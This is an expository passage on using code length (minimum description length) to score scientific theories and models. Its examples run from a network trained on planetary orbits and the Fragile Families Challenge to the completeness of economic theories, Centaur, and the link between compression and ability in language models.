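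The researchers tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. If it had, it should need little further training to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a symbolic regression program to find the formula that best matched the network's predictions.

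The formulas made no physical sense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass and left out distance. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. The main fault was in the network's predictions, because the same search program recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The program could also have contributed, since Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found that it overfits noisy data.

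MDL would easily choose a short program that applied Newton's laws over the network if anyone entered it as a candidate, because the program would predict the positions at least as well and take far fewer bits to describe. Training adjusted the network until it predicted well, but did not lead it to that program. A model that compresses the data well therefore may not have found the underlying law.

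*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, so it had to learn the geometry of space from examples, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the trained network's internal representation had an R² of only 0.86, and that a circular orbit appeared in that representation as four blurred clouds. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it can't measure distance reliably.

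Using fewer intervals helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that ordinary numbers worked less well than intervals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input. They added noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to cope with such errors. Ordinary numbers then gave better results than intervals at every amount of data they tried.

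These changes produced a Keplerian network, which fitted an ellipse to the planet's whole path so far and continued the curve. To get a Newtonian network, the researchers also had to restrict its input to the planet's most recent positions. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one if the time step is short. With this restriction, the network could no longer fit an ellipse to a long path, and representations of the gravitational force appeared inside it.

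Liu and colleagues tested this on simplified orbits, with one planet at a time around a fixed sun. For such orbits, continuing the ellipse (Kepler's method) and calculating the force (Newton's) give the same positions, so perfect versions of both would encode the positions equally well. The data therefore gave no reason to prefer Newton's method, and the preference for it came from the researchers' decision to shorten the network's memory.

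## Scoring theories in social science

Kepler's rule predicts most planets' periods to within a unit in the last recorded digit. Nobody has come close to that accuracy in predicting what happens to individual families. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the best-known attempt, a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

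The contest used data from a study that follows several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the families when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. At some ages they also visited the home, tested the child and questioned the child's teacher. When the contest opened in 2017, nobody outside the study had seen the data from age 15, so the organisers could use them as the test. They chose six outcomes: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family faced eviction, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training.

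Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received the six outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions, and many used machine learning. The organisers scored the predictions by squared error on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. These figures are slightly inflated because the organisers used the same families to pick the best submission and to score it. An R² of 0.2 saves 0.16 bits per family, and an R² of 0.05 saves 0.04.

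The organisers also ran a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best submission and better than many of the others.

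The models therefore scored nearly the same. Even the two most dissimilar submissions made predictions that were closer to each other than the best submission's were to the truth, and combining submissions gave no substantial improvement. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. Every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades, and on families that were evicted.

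We should expect this pattern when little is predictable. Suppose 6% of families face eviction and a model can do no better than give every family that probability. Recording an eviction then takes 4.1 bits, and recording its absence takes 0.09. A better model might give one of the evicted families a probability of 10%, which reduces the 4.1 bits to 3.3. That improvement is less than a bit, much smaller than the difference of about four bits between families that were evicted and those that weren't. The families that were hard to predict need not have been unusual beforehand, and no team could tell them apart from the rest.

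### Chance, missing causes or too few families

The result was awkward because researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile it with the belief that social scientists understand how lives unfold. Perhaps social scientists understand less than they thought. Perhaps prediction is the wrong test, since a careful description of the gap in wealth between black and white Americans is useful even if it can't predict any one person's wealth. Or perhaps they understand lives correctly but lack a theory of why such outcomes are hard to predict.

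The low R² alone doesn't show where the error comes from. Some of it may be chance, some may come from causes the survey didn't cover, and some may arise because a few thousand families are too few to learn from. To investigate, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divide the error into two parts. One part would remain however many families the study included, because the data leave out events after the last interview and factors that nobody measured, and because some factors were measured badly. The other part is learning error, which more families would reduce. Forty families are enough to show that these sources of error exist, but not to measure how much each contributes.

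A rough calculation suggests that learning error could matter a lot. A variable that accounted for 1% of the variance in grades would save about 15 bits over the 2,121 families whose outcomes the teams could see. Picking it out of 12,942 variables takes nearly 14 bits and stating its coefficient takes more than five, so MDL would leave the variable out even if its effect were real. If grades depend on dozens of such influences, teams in a contest of this size could miss many of them, although methods that combine many weak variables can recover part of the loss.

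In work summarised in the forum post *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian propose two less familiar reasons why the human sciences seem to predict badly. The first, the Rigid Demands hypothesis, starts from the assumption that people judge a field by its most impressive predictions. A physicist who can't predict the path of each particle in a gas can study pressure and temperature instead, but an education researcher whose funders want to know whether a programme raises future earnings has to answer that question. The more questions a field can try, the better its best prediction will be, even if its questions are no easier on average. If difficulty varied at random between 0 and 1, the easiest of a hundred questions would typically score about 0.01, and the easiest of five about 0.17.

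According to their second hypothesis, Fruit in the Hand, evolution and upbringing have already solved the easy problems, leaving psychologists with the harder ones. Anyone can predict that people in a quiet room will look up if someone screams and smashes a glass, so nobody counts that prediction as science.

The three philosophers give about even odds that at least one of these ideas explains more than 1% of the differences between fields, and a 1% chance that they explain more than half. Neither hypothesis would have raised any team's R², but both affect how to interpret it. The organisers picked outcomes that covered a range of subjects, and the teams couldn't swap eviction for something more predictable. The second hypothesis also raises the question of which baseline to use. Most people would guess that a child with good grades at nine will have good grades at fifteen, but a model gets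 credit for predicting this if the baseline predicts the same average for everyone.

### Completeness

Whether an R² of 0.2 is good depends on how much anyone could have predicted from the same information. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of a model that is right 55% of the time. That would be a striking success at predicting whether a share price will rise, and a dismal failure at predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore measure a theory's completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in error that the theory attains:

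completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible prediction from the same inputs. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate it by putting the same question to many people and making a lookup table that lists the average or most common answer to each question. No rule that sees only the question can do better than a perfect version of this table. Fudenberg and colleagues always tested the theories and the table on answers that they had not used for fitting. They studied three tasks:

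| Task | Naive error | Best theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Choosing a move in a game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Inventing a coin toss | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the first task, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a lottery with two possible prizes. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability, achieves only 11% of the possible improvement over this rule. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people can also distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, achieves 95%. Its error is still 65% of the naive rule's, so it would look mediocre if judged by R². Most of the remaining error comes from students valuing the same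 lottery differently, which no theory based only on the lottery could predict.

The second task was to predict which of three moves a player would choose in an unfamiliar game. The leading theory, the cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that some players choose at random, others give the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the simpler types. Its completeness was 68% in games where no move is always worse than another. In games where one move was by far the best reply to random play, people mostly chose that move, and completeness rose to 97%.

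In the third task, people tried to imitate eight tosses of a fair coin, and the theories predicted the eighth toss from the first seven. People switch between heads and tails too often, and both tested theories include this habit. But even the lookup table would save only about 0.017 bits of the one bit that each toss takes. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a much smaller table, based only on the number of heads in the first seven tosses, achieves 59% of the possible improvement. The theories clearly miss a pattern, but capturing it would barely shorten the total code length.

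Social science is therefore much less uniform than the Fragile Families result suggests. However, completeness depends on the chosen inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues also sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and made separate predictions for each group. The lookup table's error on the remaining lotteries was then about 55, so some of what had looked like noise was predictable from a person's other answers. Prospect theory, fitted to each group separately, did nearly as well, with an error of 57.

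### Restrictiveness

A theory can be nearly complete because it is right, or because its adjustable constants let it fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure this flexibility in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* They generate random data sets that satisfy a few common-sense constraints. For lotteries, a valuation must lie between the two prizes, and improving a lottery must not lower its value. They then fit the theory to each data set and divide its error by the naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the theory fits every generated data set perfectly and 1 if it never does better than the naive rule.

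| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Lotteries** | | |
| Prospect theory | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, distorted probabilities only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 18% | 0.81 |
| **Games** | | |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 44% | 0.92 |
| Best reply to random play, with errors | 73% | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, with errors | 73% | 0.82 |

Some of the completeness figures differ from the earlier ones because the lotteries here involve only gains, and the theories of games have to predict how often people choose each move, rather than just the most common move.

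Prospect theory achieves 71% of the possible improvement even on invented data, which makes its 95% on real data less impressive. The theories of games fit invented data very badly and real data much better, which is stronger evidence that they describe something about people. Restrictiveness also depends on how the researchers generate the invented data. When they varied the distribution slightly, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was 0.50 on lotteries with three prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for the theory.

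One theory ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both measures, restrictiveness and completeness. A model in which players best reply to random play, with errors, is better on both than the plain cognitive hierarchy model. Expected utility is more restrictive than prospect theory but much less complete, and Fudenberg, Gao and Liang leave it to the analyst to decide how to weigh the two measures.

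### Pricing a theory in bits

Code length measures a theory's fit and its flexibility in the same unit, bits. In *Theory as data compression*, the economist Carlos Cueva scores theories with the NML code. A theory's score is the code length of the data under its best-fitting constants, plus a penalty for flexibility that grows with the range of data sets the theory could have fitted. For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, that penalty is 1.3 bits.

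The complexity penalty can differ widely between theories with the same number of constants. Cueva compares a version of expected utility with the dual theory of choice, in which people value each extra dollar equally but distort probabilities. Each has two constants. In expected utility, both constants affect how quickly extra money loses its appeal, so changing one has a similar effect to changing the other. In the dual theory, one constant sets the shape of the distortion and the other its height, so the theory can produce many more patterns of choices. For an experiment with 50 lotteries, the penalty is 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the dual theory.

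Cueva then simulated 10,000 experiments with each theory and checked how often various criteria identified the theory that had produced the data. When the data came from the dual theory, every criterion was correct at least 99% of the time. When they came from expected utility, the common criteria AIC and BIC, which penalise theories by their number of constants, were correct 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on answers left out of the fitting, was correct 68% of the time, and MDL 99%. The conditions were favourable, because one of the two theories was always exactly right and the analyst knew the amount of noise.

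The design of the experiment also affects the complexity penalty. If all the prizes are of similar size, changing the constant that governs the value of money hardly affects the predictions, and the penalty for that constant falls almost to zero. In one such design, cross-validation correctly identified a one-constant version of expected utility only 56% of the time, while MDL did so 99% of the time. Analysts can calculate the penalty before collecting data, so they can check which theory a design will favour.

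In that design, an analyst who wants to predict more answers of the same kind might reasonably prefer the wrong theory, as cross-validation did. The prizes varied so little that estimates of the true theory's constant were unstable, and the wrong theory often gave steadier predictions on the left-out answers. MDL was better at identifying which theory had generated the data.

### Relating the price to the other measures

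The same paper translates three older measures into code lengths. The first is predictive success, which the economist Reinhard Selten used to score theories that permit some outcomes and rule out others. It equals the share of observations that the theory permits minus the share of possible outcomes that it permits. A theory that permits every outcome or none scores zero.

Cueva applies both scores to an experiment in which 96 people each chose a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each person stated what they would do if they moved first, and how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. These three choices give eight possible strategies, so a plain list takes three bits per person. The best of the five theories was *Homo moralis*, in which people give some weight to what would happen if everyone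 acted as they do. It permits three of the eight strategies, and 55% of the participants chose one of those. The code based on this theory takes 3.20 bits per person, longer than the plain list, even though the theory's predictive success looks respectable at 0.55 − 0.375, or about 0.18.

The code is longer because recording a person who breaks the theory's rule takes extra bits, while Selten's measure counts a miss only as the absence of a hit. When Cueva allowed random deviations from the theory, with deviations less likely the more a person lost by them, the code shortened to 2.68 bits per person, 11% less than the plain list. The purely selfish theory, *Homo oeconomicus*, saved nothing even with random deviations.

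A running tally describes the data more briefly than any of these theories. If sender and receiver start by treating the eight strategies as equally likely and update the probabilities with Laplace's rule after each person, the 96 strategies take 2.47 bits each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Homo moralis*, the best of the theories, because its code fits the constants to each person separately and uses no information from the others.

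The code-length version of completeness measures errors in bits instead of prediction errors. It is the share of the possible saving that a theory achieves, and the entropy of the answers limits how large that saving can be. In the prisoner's dilemma data, the observed frequencies have an entropy of 2.29 bits per person, so *Homo moralis* achieves about 45% of the possible saving. A penalty for flexibility replaces restrictiveness, since it also depends on how well a theory can fit data sets that did not occur. Fit and flexibility are now both measured in bits, so they can be added to give a single total for ranking any two theories.

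### Which theories the price favours

The ranking tends to favour simpler theories. In the Zurich lottery data, 179 students each valued 50 lotteries, and Cueva chose a theory for each student separately. Under MDL, a theory with a single constant for distorted probabilities best described 86 students, and the full version of prospect theory, with four constants, best described 15. The full version was best for 76 students under AIC and 78 under cross-validation. As with the Friedmann equation, a better score for the shorter formula on 50 noisy answers doesn't show that the longer one is false.

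The complexity penalty in this case also depends on how small the errors are allowed to be. If a theory allows arbitrarily small errors, it can give arbitrarily high probability density to the exact data, and its penalty becomes infinite. Cueva set a minimum error size based on the experiment, which recorded valuations in steps of one-twentieth of the difference between the prizes.

Another data set measured how much less people value money they will receive later. It pooled 67 people's answers at six delays, from three months to four years. In exponential discounting, money loses value at a constant rate. In hyperbolic discounting, the rate falls as the delay grows. A third theory, constant sensitivity, allows the rate to fall or rise. Constant sensitivity fitted the data best and scored best under AIC, BIC and cross-validation, but hyperbolic discounting scored best under MDL because its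 complexity penalty was lower. Hyperbolic discounting achieved 86% of the possible compression, against 85% for constant sensitivity and 82% for exponential discounting.

A tick in a table overstates this result. Hyperbolic discounting wins by 0.9 bits in total, or odds of about two to one. The calculation also treats six answers from one person as if they came from six people, so the data contain less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests.

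It may not be right to penalize prospect theory for the full range of behaviour its formula allows, because economists who use it already have a good idea of its constants. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scores theories without fitting them to the new data. She draws the constants at random from a distribution based on published estimates and averages the resulting errors. For the Zurich lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility, which is much less complete when fitted, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what they expected, kept only 3%. The published estimates also rule out most of the behaviour that prospect theory's formula allows. With them included, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion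 and far more complete.

In MDL terms, the published estimates work like the weather service's short symbol for three-day memory. But Einsiedler's average penalises a theory more heavily for being vague about its constants than a code that mixes the candidate values would. If two values are equally plausible, and the data take two bits under one and ten under the other, her average is six bits. A code that averages the two probabilities takes only about three, because the better value contributes most of the averaged probability.

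### Centaur and the scoring of human choices

Psychologists have long had the same problem of comparing models that differ in flexibility, such as Fechner's and Stevens's laws of sensation. In *Counting probability distributions* (2000), Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt interpreted the MDL penalty geometrically, as a measure of how many distinguishable patterns a model can produce. This works for models with a few constants. Nobody can calculate the penalty for a large neural network, so researchers score those networks by log-likelihood on the choices of people who were not in the training data.

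For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) collected 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and named the result Centaur. On new participants, Centaur needed an average of 0.44 nats (0.63 bits) per choice. The specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments needed 0.56 nats, and Llama without the extra training needed 0.58.

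Centaur's lead over the specialised models is about 0.17 bits per choice, or 1.7 million bits over ten million choices, which is far too large to be chance. But Centaur would still lose under a plain two-part code, because its training added roughly a hundred million adjustable weights, and writing them down would take many more bits than the lead saves. The score on new participants doesn't count those bits, so it is a fair measure of how well Centaur predicts but gives little indication of whether Centaur is a good theory in Burfoot's sense.

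Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions show that it understands the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from some experiments or replaced them with an order to always choose the same option. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, although a person who read the new instructions would have behaved differently. It was presumably relying on regularities in the sequence of choices.

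Log-likelihood rewards such regularities because it scores each choice given the person's actual earlier choices. A model can score well by predicting that someone will repeat their earlier choices, much as persistence did with the forty days of weather. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) had Centaur take part in experiments itself, continuing from its own choices, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's. These tests cover a small part of Centaur's range and don't overturn its lead in prediction, but they show that this lead can't establish what Centaur has learned about the mind.

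### Finding the best possible prediction

Code length can rank theories even when nobody knows the best possible prediction, since that limit is the same for all of them. But judging whether the top-ranked theory is good requires knowing the limit. A lookup table gives a reasonable estimate of it in the laboratory, where many people answer each question. It would fail for the Fragile Families data, because no two families are likely to share the same values on all 12,942 variables. Each row would then hold one family, and the table could predict nothing about a new one.

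*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual substitute for the lowest achievable error, which is the error of a flexible machine-learning program. By this standard, economic theories are nearly complete for predicting how people value simple lotteries and how much they cooperate on average in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They fall far short for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for predicting how often people choose each move in a game.

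The substitute can make a theory look better than it is, because the program may miss patterns in the data. When Fudenberg and colleagues used an ensemble of decision trees to predict moves in games, the ensemble's error was 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the lookup table. Using the ensemble instead of the table as the limit would have raised the cognitive hierarchy model's completeness from 68% to 81%.

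A real gap can show researchers where to look for a better theory. Liang describes a study of games that a machine-learning program predicted correctly and the leading theory got wrong. The players in those games were avoiding risk. Once the researchers added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the program and continued to do well on new games. Binz and colleagues similarly used Centaur to find choices that a simple model ought to have predicted but did not. Liang also reports that machine-learning programs beat economic models of risky choice on the kind of data the programs were trained on, but did worse when transferred to other experiments. A theory that falls a little short of the limit in one experiment may therefore still predict the results of other experiments better.

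For the Fragile Families Challenge, the best available substitute for the limit on predictive accuracy is the accuracy of the best of the 160 submissions. By that measure, the four-variable benchmark would look nearly complete for some outcomes. But the teams may all have missed the same things, so nobody knows whether an R² of 0.2 is close to the limit or far below it.

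## Why code length tracks ability in language models

Language models are the best-known case in which a shorter code goes with greater ability. Developers train them to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Training reduces the loss, which is the model's average code length per token, usually measured in nats.

### From loss to bits per byte

Each developer chooses a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so losses per token are not comparable between models. Bits per byte are. A byte is eight bits and holds one character of plain English text. The conversion is

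bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports a small model with a loss of 2.6 nats per token on web pages, where tokens average 3.92 bytes. Dividing 2.6 by ln 2 (0.693) gives 3.75 bits per token. That corresponds to a perplexity of 13.5, as if the model were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens each time. Dividing 3.75 by 3.92 gives 0.96 bits per byte, so the model compresses the text to 12% of its original size.

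Suppose another model splits the same pages into longer tokens, averaging 4.6 bytes, and has a loss of 2.9. Its loss per token is higher because longer tokens are harder to predict, but it needs fewer of them, and at 0.91 bits per byte it compresses the pages better. Some researchers use bits per character instead, which is nearly the same for English.

Good models differ only slightly in bits per byte. The general-purpose compressor gzip compresses Wikipedia text to 2.58 bits per byte, and a transformer trained on modest hardware compresses it to 0.85. Badger and Neligeorge cite figures for a harder mixture of texts of 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for the largest Llama 3.1, both of which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

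### What more scale can remove

Loss falls smoothly as developers enlarge a model and its training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law equivalent to the one that Finzi and colleagues used to estimate structure:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to its limited training data.

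Suppose E is 1.7 nats, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and α and β are both 0.3. The loss is then 2.1. Increasing the parameters and the data tenfold halves both terms, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and the loss drops to 1.9. Another tenfold increase in both brings it to 1.8. Each step multiplies the computation by about a hundred, and after the second, E makes up 94% of the loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which fits the same formula to models that don't write strictly from left to right, treats it as a lower bound that no model reaches. In practice, E is extrapolated, and the estimates are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues estimated it from separate samples of small training runs and got wildly different results.

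E also depends on how much of the preceding text the model can use. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and concluded that the entropy per letter levels off after about 100 letters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the game with language models. For web pages, the code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested. Poetry took more bits, and its code length seemed to level off. So some of the code length that looks irreducible with one page of context can be removed by giving the model several pages.

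### Why the unpredictable words do little harm

Most of the bits in a text encode unpredictable word choices. These choices take about as many bits under one good model as under another, so those bits mostly cancel in a comparison. This doesn't explain what the remaining differences between good models consist of.

One argument is that text consists mostly of knowledge and reasoning. A photograph of a meadow records every blade of grass, but someone who writes about the meadow leaves out nearly all of that detail and describes who was there, what they did and why. A model of photographs can save bits by predicting the sensory detail better, but in text little of it is left to predict. Common spelling and grammar remain, but every good model learns these easily. A good model can therefore outperform the others mainly by better predicting words that depend on facts or on following what the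 text has established.

"The waiter brought us the" could end in many ways, so any good model will need several bits for the next word. Models differ more on "The capital of Australia is". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 95% needs 0.07 bits to encode it, while one that gives Canberra 20% and Sydney a higher probability needs 2.3. After "We had 17 sheep and sold 9, which left", the correct number takes few bits only for a model that can subtract.

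A direct test would compare two good models, find the words that one encoded in fewer bits than the other, and sort the savings into categories such as facts, reasoning and style. The closest evidence so far comes from Scheibner and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and checked its code length at intervals. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their best, while its predictions from long contexts kept improving slowly. This fits the argument, because spelling and grammar depend mostly on nearby text, while following a story takes a longer context. But a longer context also makes it easier to predict a name repeated from the first line of a web page, which requires no reasoning.

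Another of their results fits this argument less well. The four models they compared differed most with fewer than 100 characters of context, where spelling and grammar should matter most. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four agreed almost perfectly. The opening characters are a tiny part of a long text and hardly affect its total code length, but good models evidently still differ on the easy part. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much of the gap between models it explains.

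### Comparing many models

A simpler test ignores where the savings come from and checks whether models with shorter codes get better marks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, did this with 31 openly available models from 2023 and early 2024. Of these, 19 were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. The researchers collected roughly 100 million characters of recent text in each of three areas and paired each collection with benchmarks:

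| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | Five, including quiz and exam questions |
| Coding | Code from GitHub, mainly Python | Three, all in Python |
| Mathematics | Research papers | Four, including school word problems |

The average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would be a perfect line. The line typically missed a model's average score by 3.1 percentage points, which is not much more than rewording the questions can change it. Models with quite different internal designs fit the same line.

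Compression tracks ability more closely when the text matches the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. On MMLU, an exam benchmark, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. For word problems that models solved by writing short programs, a mixture of Python and mathematics papers gave a better fit than either alone. These results give some support to the idea that the bits saved reflect particular knowledge and skills.

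Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they had apparently seen some of the benchmark questions in training and scored above the fitted line. This was reasonable, but it makes the fit look closer. The correlation also doesn't show that compressing better makes a model more able. The models ranged from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything.

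When Xuyang, Luo and colleagues repeated the coding comparison with newer code models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), they found no clear relation between compression and scores, linear or otherwise. They suspected that the tests were at fault. The benchmarks covered only Python completion, and some models lost marks for giving answers in the wrong format. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B produced 136 blank answers.

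Xuyang and colleagues therefore tested writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. They also briefly trained each model on about 5,000 more examples to teach it the expected format, after which StarCoder2-3B left only one answer blank. With these changes the relation reappeared, but it was curved. Bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, and the logarithmic fit had about half the error of a straight line (0.057 against 0.115).

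In an exponential relation, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If saving 0.1 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 25%, saving another 0.1 raises it to 31%. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier study covered only the tail of the curve, which is nearly straight. The curve can't continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%. The curve also fitted individual tasks less well than their average, with code repair varying the most. Code length therefore seems good enough to rank models broadly, but not to predict a particular score.

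Both studies used base models, which have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose text compressors, and many now also use tools. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the measure to whole systems, such as a chess model combined with a program that rules out illegal moves. Adding components shortened the code in all five settings tested, but the experiments were small.

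### Holding the training data fixed

Two models can have the same loss on one text and still be good at different things if they learned from different data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved models that differed in training data, tokenizer, design, size, context length or training settings. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the training data moved the models onto a clearly different curve, while changing any of the other factors made little difference.

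The pattern is visible in four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training. Two are transformers of the Llama type. The other two use Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Lower losses are better:

| Training data | Design | Loss on educational web pages | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
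|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

All four models do about equally well on the educational web pages, which come from a collection that none of them trained on. But the models trained on C4, a large set of ordinary web pages, are better at HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to an everyday scene, while those trained on the Pile, a more varied collection, are better at the exam questions in MMLU. On both benchmarks, the training data matters more than the model's design.

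Ability here means loss on the right answer rather than the share of questions a model gets right. This measure gives smoother curves but is a weaker standard. One model's loss fell steadily on a set of hard science questions, although it never chose answers better than chance.

Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation between code length and ability even though their models had learned from different data. This is probably because the models varied widely in ability and most of their developers used similar web text, so differences in data moved a model only slightly off the trend line. Between two models with nearly equal loss, a shift of that size could determine which is better.

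Lourie and colleagues call the result for fixed data the perplexity–capability correspondence, and they use it to run experiments with less compute. If two designs learn from the same data, the one that reaches a lower loss should also be more able, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. They tried this on whether a transformer should rescale its internal values before each processing step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained about 1,500 small models, with 4 to 134 million parameters, using roughly as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

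On several easy benchmarks, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both pre-norm and post-norm models, so the correspondence between loss and accuracy held. Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested, in agreement with the field's earlier conclusion. Extrapolating to larger sizes was unreliable, because the fitted formulas predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two shared one. Lourie and colleagues also warn that the correspondence breaks down when the data change, so this method can't show which training data to use.

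### Text models that compress pictures and sound

A language model can also compress data quite unlike its training text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on text. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, leaving out the size of the model:

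| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, a stronger general compressor | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. It beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures.)

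Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success at compressing photographs to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the regularities of each piece of data as it processes it. The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, could not do this and more than doubled the size of the photographs. But Chinchilla may not have recognised what the photographs showed. When the researchers gave it the left half of each row of pixels and had it generate the rest, the continuation began plausibly and then degenerated. Chinchilla's lead over PNG could come entirely from regularities among nearby pixels.

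They also turned gzip into a predictor by giving higher probability to next bytes that lengthened the compressed file less. The images it generated were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Mazor, Morgan and Pass proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026) that good compressors do not always make good predictors, which may partly explain the noise.

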